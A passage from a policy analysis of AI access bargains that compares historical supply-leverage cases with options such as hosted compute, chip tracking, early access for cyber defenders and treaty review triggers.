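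But safeguards outlasted the monopoly. The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union and France, published common guidelines in 1978, so a country couldn't escape inspections by switching suppliers. They also agreed to restrain sales of enrichment technology. An AI supplier can't count on similar help from its rivals, since countries can download China's open-weight models without accepting inspections.

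### Communications satellites

From March 1999, the United States licensed exports of commercial communications satellites and their parts as if they were weapons. Congress had ordered the change after American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches. The new rules also affected sales to allies and made it very difficult to launch a satellite with American parts on a Chinese rocket.

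European manufacturers could already build comparable satellites, and the French company Alcatel designed satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched the first of these, Apstar 6, in 2005, six years after the rules changed. Estimates of the American share of satellite manufacturing vary with what they count, but most show it falling from well over half in the late 1990s to about half or less a decade later. The telecoms slump after 2000 and European industrial policy probably also contributed to the decline.

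The US government was slow to respond when sales fell because Congress had set the satellites' category by law, so officials couldn't reclassify them on their own. Congress changed the law in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the ordinary export rules in November 2014, although the ban on exports to China remained.

Some of the American leverage had moved from satellites to components, because the French manufacturer could replace American satellite builders but not all of their suppliers. In 2013, the American company Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement over export violations that included electronics used in the supposedly American-free satellites. The manufacturer, by then called Thales Alenia Space, dropped the product line.

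### HIV medicines

Patents and high prices kept most poor countries from buying HIV medicines, even though nobody banned their export. In 2000, a year's treatment with three patented medicines typically cost $10,000 to $15,000 per person, though some African governments were beginning to get discounts. The patent holders wanted revenue and respect for their patents, so their leverage was commercial.

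Indian companies could legally copy HIV medicines because India then granted patents on the processes for making medicines but not on the medicines themselves. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a three-drug combination for $350 per patient a year to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières and $600 to governments. The $350 price was at least 96% below the usual price of the patented medicines.

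The patent holders' position weakened within months. Merck and Bristol-Myers Squibb announced further price cuts for poor countries in March, and 39 companies dropped a lawsuit against South Africa's medicines law in April. In November, members of the World Trade Organization affirmed that governments could authorise copies of patented medicines to protect public health. Some patent holders later licensed Indian companies to make newer medicines.

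After prices fell, most patients still went untreated at first because poor countries also needed money, clinics and staff. The American aid programme PEPFAR provided much of the money from 2003 and eventually bought mostly generic medicines. Patent holders kept more control over the newer medicines used when a first treatment failed, especially after India began granting patents on medicines in 2005.

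### Chip lithography, where the leverage lasted

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light, which they produce by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and each costs around $200 million or more. ASML relies on suppliers with rare skills, including Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors and its American subsidiary for the light source.

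The Dutch government, under American pressure, has blocked sales of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China since 2019. No other seller has appeared. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC still made an advanced phone chip by 2023, using older lithography machines and more processing steps. The Netherlands began restricting exports of some of those older machines the same year. At the end of 2025, China reportedly had a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made working chips.

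The etching machines show that being difficult to make isn't enough if equivalents are available elsewhere. They are used in the same factories, but China had comparable ones by 2014. Congress had anticipated this in 1979, when it told the Defense Department to concentrate on manufacturing know-how and "keystone" equipment that controlled countries lacked.

The United States couldn't have done this alone, because the only seller was Dutch. The leverage depended on a few allied governments and companies keeping to the same policy, and any agreement between AI suppliers would too.

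### Free copies and second sellers

| Case | Rival supply | Time until leverage clearly fell | Where some leverage remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Free copies, and foreign sellers | About 8 years, from the 40-bit deal to the rules of 2000 | Government and network customers |
| Uranium enrichment | Second sellers | About 10 years, from the halt in contracts to mostly idle plants | Common rules among suppliers, enrichment technology |
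| Satellites | Second sellers | About 6 years, to the first satellite sold as free of American parts | Components |
| HIV medicines | A copied recipe, but each pill still had to be made | Months | Newer medicines, donors' money |
| Advanced lithography | None so far | Not within 6 years | The machines themselves |

A second seller has limited capacity and usually charges for its product. The first supplier can compete on price, or persuade the second to ask for the same conditions. Neither works against free copies that are already in circulation. For a state choosing between two suppliers, the most burdensome obligations it would accept cost

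*(rival's price − first supplier's price) + extra value of the first supplier's product*

Suppose two suppliers offer the same uranium enrichment, one at $110 a unit and the other at $100. A large reactor needs very roughly 120,000 units a year, so its owner would save about $1.2 million a year by choosing the cheaper supplier and might accept obligations costing up to that amount. If a rival's product is free, a supplier can't undercut it without paying the customer, so it has to offer a better product.

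Open weights are like encryption software because Moonshot can't take back a copy or raise its price. Running them is more like making the pills, because each answer uses chips and electricity. The national chat service in the earlier example would cost $67 million a year on rented chips. A giver that hosted an equally good model for free could therefore ask for obligations costing up to $67 million a year in return, even though the weights are free.

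Compute is closer to uranium enrichment, where a rival needs large plants that take years to build. The comparison with lithography machines also applies to the most advanced chips, because making them depends on those machines.

### How much five cases can support

Suppliers lost their leverage in four of these five cases, but the sample is too selective to support a general loss rate of 80%. The cases are famous partly because they are dramatic, and lithography is included because it turned out differently. A proper estimate would start from a complete list of controls and supply agreements, including those that worked for decades without attracting much attention. The full set of the government's foreign availability assessments would be a better sample than these five cases, though it would leave out technologies nobody asked the government to assess.

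The figures also measure different things. The encryption figure is the time until the rules changed, the HIV figure is the time until prices fell, and the satellite figure is the time until a rival product appeared. The satellite figure would be 15 years if it measured the time until American rules changed.

The effect of rival supply is difficult to separate from other causes. Diffie and Landau also attribute the end of encryption controls to the Internet, free-speech lawsuits and the military's wish to buy ordinary commercial software. According to Montange, American uranium enrichment suffered because forecasts of nuclear power were wrong by a factor of about ten. Some American enrichment plants would have stood idle even without foreign competitors.

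Only the uranium case closely resembles an access bargain. Encryption and satellite controls were mainly meant to keep technology away from other countries, so they are decent evidence of how rivals respond but weak evidence of what a government would accept in return for access.

### What to expect for weights and compute

Prices are likely to adjust much faster than habits. Cipla's offer affected the patent holders within months, and companies can start selling access to an open-weight model on the day its weights come out. Strong encryption took far longer to reach ordinary users, because they relied on the standard products. Many ministries will probably keep paying for a familiar closed model for years after a free one could do the work. But this doesn't give a negotiator lasting leverage, because burdensome obligations give a ministry good reason to look for alternatives.

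The enrichment and satellite cases suggest that leverage from compute lasts about five to ten years after rivals start to invest seriously. That would be long enough for the five-year agreement Finke proposes, but not for a treaty with no end date. The leverage could last longer if the newest chips continue to depend on machines that only one company makes.

Suppliers usually resisted at first, then loosened their terms or cut prices. Companies that were losing sales did so within months, while governments took eight years for encryption and fifteen for satellites. AI companies may therefore undercut an access bargain by offering cheaper commercial access before governments agree on the bargain's terms. They haven't clearly begun to do so. Closed models still cost several times as much as open ones, and the ratio has shown no trend since 2023.

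In the four cases where leverage fell, part of it moved to something harder to replace. For AI, it would most likely move to chips, hosting and the newest models. The uranium case suggests that a supplier can also lose leverage by promising more than it can deliver. In 1974, the United States had guaranteed fuel that it didn't yet have the plants to enrich, which gave customers good reason to look for other suppliers. A country that guarantees hosted AI would need to reserve enough compute for the signatories before its own companies and citizens could claim it.

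## Choosing what can still be offered

A giver can ask three questions about each item it might put into an offer:

1. Can it keep the item from states that don't sign?
2. Can those states get something similar for free, or from a rival supplier?
3. Can it take the item back if a member breaks the terms?

Published weights do badly on all three questions. The table gives rough answers for other items as of December 2026.

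| Item | Can the giver keep it from non-members? | Free or rival version | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted compute | Yes | Commercial rental, if the state can pay and its laws allow it | Yes, almost at once |
| Shipped chips | Mostly, apart from smuggling | Few good ones yet; Chinese chips could change that | Only future deliveries |
| Hosted frontier model | Yes | Free models about six months behind | Yes, almost at once |
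| Early access for network defenders | Yes, except for fixes to shared software | Free models, many months later | Yes, but flaws already fixed stay fixed |
| Guaranteed upgrades and prices | Yes | Competition among hosts | Yes |
| Engineering support | Yes | Chinese companies, commercial hosts | Only future help |
| Money | Yes | Other donors and lenders | Only future payments |

### Chips for Peace

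Compute is the strongest offer for most states, partly because so few companies can supply it. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of nuclear equipment that the main exporting countries control has 6 to 59, according to Belfield.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed an access bargain based on this concentration. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to a common standard aimed at catastrophic risks. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. Members would also cooperate to keep non-members from getting high-risk AI, partly by restricting exports of chips and cloud computing. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies held over 90% of the chip supply chain by value.

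A central organisation would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. The organisation's experts and the other members would check compliance. A state that failed to comply could be expelled, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

Poorer members could choose from benefits such as subsidised frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity and cash. O'Keefe wants these states to help design the offer from the start, since their needs differ and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

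Free models have weakened the software part of this threat since 2024, but not the hardware part. But O'Keefe acknowledges that chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Refusing to sell them to a country therefore also hurts its hospitals and universities, which makes the threat harder to carry out against a poor country than against a rival power.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

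The United States came close to rationing chips worldwide in the last days of the Biden administration. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, divided countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A few close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under a US arms embargo remained barred, and most countries fell in between.

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) says officials would normally approve licences until the country's imports reached its allocation, and then refuse them. Small orders didn't count towards the allocation. Companies could apply for a special status that let them build data centres outside it. Those with the broadest version of this status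 had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country.

A company could get the special status only by making security commitments that officials could verify and promising not to use the chips to violate human rights. This gave foreign firms a reason to adopt American standards, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It was a kind of access bargain, though mostly with companies rather than governments.

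The rule treated models very differently from chips. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a threshold no existing model had reached. It exempted all open-weight models, and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. The second exemption worked like an automatic version of the foreign availability test, since control over a closed model would lapse as soon as somebody released a stronger open-weight one.

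The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Kirkland (2025). American companies and foreign partners had protested. The department did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, as part of a new one.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that limits on chips would push the middle group towards open models, and so towards China, which develops the most of them. The warning is plausible, but Chinese open models have spread widely even without the rule. The argument about resentment seems stronger. According to CSIS, Malaysia was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and a government in that position will see a quota as a penalty, whatever rewards it gets for good behaviour.

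### The chip rules in force now

The November 2026 rule extended licence requirements to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries but set no worldwide quotas. It also restored older requirements for several groups of countries and removed the export category that the diffusion rule had created for model weights.

The rule's main change is that it covers rented computing. Since 2009, US officials had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule closes this loophole, and mentions Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of selling such access.

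The licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to the combined total of linked data centres.

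The condition still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence, even if somebody else bought the chips. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". The United States can't switch off the chips, so this is a legal threat to future supplies. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's claims about past arrangements could be contested.

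Washington could make these licences part of an access bargain by promising Brazil quick approvals if it accepted inspections. That promise would have meant little in October, when Brazil didn't need the licences. But Brazil would be accepting inspections to get back something it had just lost, and other countries might expect the same treatment.

China's own chip purchases create another problem. The United States still allows H200 sales to China case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). An Indonesian negotiator could fairly ask why Indonesia should accept limits on its AI to get chips that China can buy without such limits. Congress may soon tighten these sales. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip bills for the annual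 defence package on 3 December. One would block sales of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, for at least 18 months.

### Counting chips

A supplier can count chips because they are physical goods made in a few factories. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity number and recording its owners in a registry, with random audits to check that the chips are where the registry lists them.

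Metering goes further and checks how busy the chips are. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip was in use, so customers' data stays private.

Chips could also help prove where they are. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The Chip Security Act, another bill before Congress, would require some way of verifying where exported chips are. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told the congressman Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately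 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia.

The bill would be too weak for an access bargain. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips before they arrive. The department would also have a year to introduce the requirement. Because the requirement would apply to exports, chips already abroad could stay outside the system. Gomes also considers older hardware a major obstacle to having chips certify what they are running.

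### Getting chips back

Shipped chips are much harder to withdraw than hosted compute, and O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme would let a state leave the agreement and keep the compute it had received.

The difference matters even if the giver delivers the chips gradually. Take the earlier example of a state that gains $1.785 billion a year from extra compute running a free model, and whose obligations cost $0.5 billion. Suppose its chips last five years and the giver replaces a fifth of them each year. If the state breaks the terms and the giver stops deliveries, this happens:

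- **First year.** The state loses a fifth of the extra compute, worth $357 million, and saves $500 million on obligations. It comes out $143 million ahead.
- **Second year.** It has lost two-fifths, worth $714 million. It is $214 million worse off that year, and $71 million worse off over the two years together.

A government that expects to be in office for a decade would keep the terms, but one facing an election next year might not. With hosted compute, breaking the terms would cost either government almost $1.3 billion in the first year.

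The recipient has the opposite worry, because a host that can enforce the terms can also abuse its position. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main risks of benefit sharing, since a powerful state could use its control to get unrelated concessions. The two sides could agree to ship the recipient enough chips to keep its hospitals and tax offices running and to host the rest of the compute abroad.

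This compromise is hardest for countries whose laws require data to stay within their borders, because all the chips they use must be there too. A giver could keep ownership of those chips and have its own staff run the data centre. The host government could still seize the building, though it might struggle to run the machines without the giver's software and passwords.

Chips supplied for inference can also train models. Monitoring for unusual activity won't always detect this, because training now includes practising tasks, which generates large numbers of answers, much as ordinary use does. The safest arrangement is for the host to run a free model itself and sell or give away the answers. The state never controls the chips, and the host can run the state's own model if it has one. A state that wants to adapt models regularly would also need some training time, which the host could meter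 separately.

### The example state with compute alone

The example state, with chips for 30% of its demand, would sign for compute alone. Its yearly gain is the part of the free model's $2.55 billion that it can't get from its own chips:

*(1 − share of demand already served) × $2.55 billion = $1.785 billion*

After obligations, the state is $1.285 billion a year better off. A giver worried about distillation or theft might prefer this offer because it keeps its best model at home.

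The gain shrinks as the state gets more out of the chips it already has.

| Demand served by its own chips | Value without signing | Gain from extra compute | Gain after obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.765 billion | $1.785 billion | $1.285 billion |
| 60% | $1.53 billion | $1.02 billion | $0.52 billion |
| 80% | $2.04 billion | $0.51 billion | $0.01 billion |
| 90% | $2.295 billion | $0.255 billion | −$0.245 billion |

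At 80%, the state should sign only if it is at least 98% sure that the giver will deliver ($0.5 billion ÷ $0.51 billion). At 30%, it needs to be only 28% sure. No government is 98% sure of a foreign promise, so the offer stops being worth signing somewhat below 80%.

To get from 30% to 80%, the same chips have to produce 2.67 times as many answers. If the compute needed for each answer halved every year, that would take 17 months. It could easily happen faster. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs were falling by about 30% a year, which explains only a factor of two. Much of the rest probably came from smaller models and better software, which a state can use on its existing chips.

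But demand may also grow, especially where people use agents. If demand doubled while the chips became 2.67 times as productive, the chips would serve only 40% of it. The missing compute would then be worth $3.06 billion a year, assuming the new uses were as valuable as the old ones.

Rented hosting is a more immediate threat to the offer. In the earlier example, the state could rent the missing 70% for $0.4 billion a year. A gift of compute would then save it only that rent, which is $0.1 billion less than its obligations cost, so the state would refuse. It would sign if the giver added a frontier model or a bit more than $0.1 billion in cash. Compute is worth about the same to the state as the money to rent it where renting works well, but much more where something blocks the market, such as a shortage of foreign currency, a refused export licence or a queue for new chips.

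Chinese chips could have the same effect as a rental market. O'Keefe wrote that Chips for Peace would be seriously weakened if China succeeded in building its own chip industry, unless China joined. Even a Chinese chip worse than a B300 would limit what an American negotiator could ask for, if it ran free models at a reasonable cost and China sold it in large numbers without asking for limits on AI. Tighter American controls on sales to China give Chinese firms more reason to buy and improve domestic chips, but they also mean China may need most of its output at home for the next few years, which would leave fewer chips to export.

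### Early access for defenders

A cyber defence team could get a new model before the public does and use it to find flaws in the country's own systems. Free models trail public closed ones by five to seven months on cyber tasks. Access from the end of training would add another four to seven months, based on the earlier figures for the wait before release, for a total lead of 9 to 14 months over free models.

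This benefit costs the giver little. AISI paid $12.50 per task for a closed model, and at that price 100,000 tasks a year would cost $1.25 million. The giver can also limit access to a few named people and monitor what they do. Some supervision is essential because a team that can find flaws in its own power grid can also find them in a neighbour's.

Fixes to widely used software also reach non-members, so the reward for signing is limited to finding flaws in systems that only the member uses. The provider can't withdraw past benefits, since a repaired system stays repaired. But it can withhold the next model, which defenders will want because attackers will be getting better models too.

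The value of access depends on how much damage it prevents. Suppose a state faces a 5% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $2 billion, and early access cuts that chance to 4%. The access is then worth $20 million a year, which could easily justify some paperwork and a few inspections, but not obligations that cost $500 million. A state whose hostile neighbour has a capable cyber force might value access many times more.

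Early access therefore suits a separate, lighter agreement. A state could get it in return for promising to protect the model from theft, report flaws responsibly and not use it for attacks. Those promises are easy for an honest government to keep and useful to whoever grants the access.

### Upgrades, prices, engineers and money

A guarantee of upgrades should define the model by its lead over free ones. Drafters could adapt the diffusion rule's exemption for closed models weaker than the best open-weight one. A treaty could require the guaranteed model to score at least a set number of points above the best free model on a named index. If no closed model is that far ahead, or the giver won't supply one that is, the giver would pay cash instead. Without such a clause, the giver could keep its promise by supplying an old model that the state could have downloaded for free.

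Price guarantees are worth less where hosts already compete. The national chat service described earlier would cost $105 million a year at Moonshot's prices, so a guaranteed 20% discount would save $21 million. A guarantee is more useful for closed models with one or two sellers, particularly to a country about to build its public services around them. The guarantee is then a form of insurance, and the state should compare its price with the cost of switching to another model.

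Engineering support can be worth more than it costs. A team of 30 engineers costs about $3 million a year. If they ran the example state's chips better and raised the share of demand it could serve from 30% to 40%, they would add $255 million a year. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommends helping partners develop useful applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier compute.

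But support of this kind also makes the state less dependent on the deal. Once local staff have learned to run the chips well, the state keeps the $255 million whether or not it honors the terms, and the gain from extra compute falls from $1.785 billion to $1.53 billion. This should suit a giver that mainly wants development. A giver more interested in leverage could send engineers only to run its own hosted services, though the recipient would have good reason to object.

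Money passes the tests best over a long agreement, because free models don't make it obsolete. It also suits countries where most people are offline and extra compute would go unused. Dennis and colleagues suggest that funding basic digital infrastructure is a promising, low-risk form of benefit sharing that could start immediately. Their other options include shares in AI companies and a global AI development fund. Shares have an advantage for a poor country that depends on free models. They would probably rise in value if closed models pulled further ahead, which is when the country would most regret that dependence.

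The weakness of offering money is that givers stop paying. O'Keefe notes that funding has been a persistent problem in arms control. A giver could make its promise more credible by putting two years of payments into an account at a neutral bank, which would release them quarterly unless an agreed panel found a breach. The giver could still withhold the remaining money after a breach, but a change in its government wouldn't immediately stop the payments.

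### Signs that an offer is losing value

Any advantage in AI becomes cheaper to copy over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, models this for dangerous capabilities. Each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and the number that want access increasingly exceeds the number the controlling states will accept. The same reasoning applies to an access bargain, as falling costs give more states an acceptable alternative to signing.

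Several signs would show this happening before a member threatened to leave:

- Members use less than half of their compute allowance, or ask to exchange it for cash.
- The rental price of a B300, or of a million tokens from the best free model, falls sharply and stays down.
- New free models do a country's ordinary work on the chips it already has.
- A Chinese supplier delivers a large order of AI chips to a third country, with software that runs popular free models without much extra work.
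- States that refused to sign report the same quality of public services as members.

A single strong free release is weaker evidence, because the lag it shortens may grow again within months and the release barely affects the value of compute.

### Review dates and triggers

A treaty could build these signs into its terms. An annual review seems about right for compute. If efficiency doubled every year and demand stayed the same, the example state would meet 60% of its demand after one year and 80% only five months later, so a review after two years would come too late. A single release can change the lag between free and frontier models, so the parties should check it every quarter and act only on changes that last.

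| Measure | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Demand that the state could serve without the deal | Above 60% | Both sides recalculate the compute offer |
| Rental price of a named type of chip | Down by a third since the last review | The cash payment rises automatically |
| Lag of the best free model on two named indexes | Under three months for two quarters in a row | Cash replaces the frontier part of the offer |
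| Compute that the giver delivers | Under 95% of the promised amount for 30 days | The state may suspend its obligations |
| Chips from a supplier outside the agreement | First large delivery of a comparable chip | Either side may call an early review |

The thresholds are illustrative, and negotiators would have to fit them to each country. Automatic payments are better than a duty to renegotiate, because a giver has little reason to hurry talks that will cost it money. For a state that can rent compute, the payment could be

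*max(0, obligation cost + agreed margin − market price of the compute supplied)*

If obligations are $0.5 billion, the margin is $0.05 billion and the compute would rent for $0.4 billion, the giver pays $0.15 billion a year. If rental prices fall by a third, the compute is worth $0.267 billion and the payment rises to $0.283 billion, but the giver's total cost hardly changes because it can also buy the compute for less.

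Both sides would have reasons to distort the inputs. A state could exaggerate its obligation cost or the capacity of its own chips, so the treaty should fix the cost at signing and have auditors measure the capacity. Public rental prices are harder to manipulate. The index for the lag should include private tests, and neither side should be able to choose a new index alone.

The treaty should also list the breaches that allow a giver to cut off access, and first require a panel's finding and perhaps 90 days' notice. In the example, a state that had broken the terms would keep access to about $440 million worth of compute during the notice period. That is a large concession from the giver, but without it a cautious government might refuse hosted compute and insist on shipped chips, which the giver couldn't get back.
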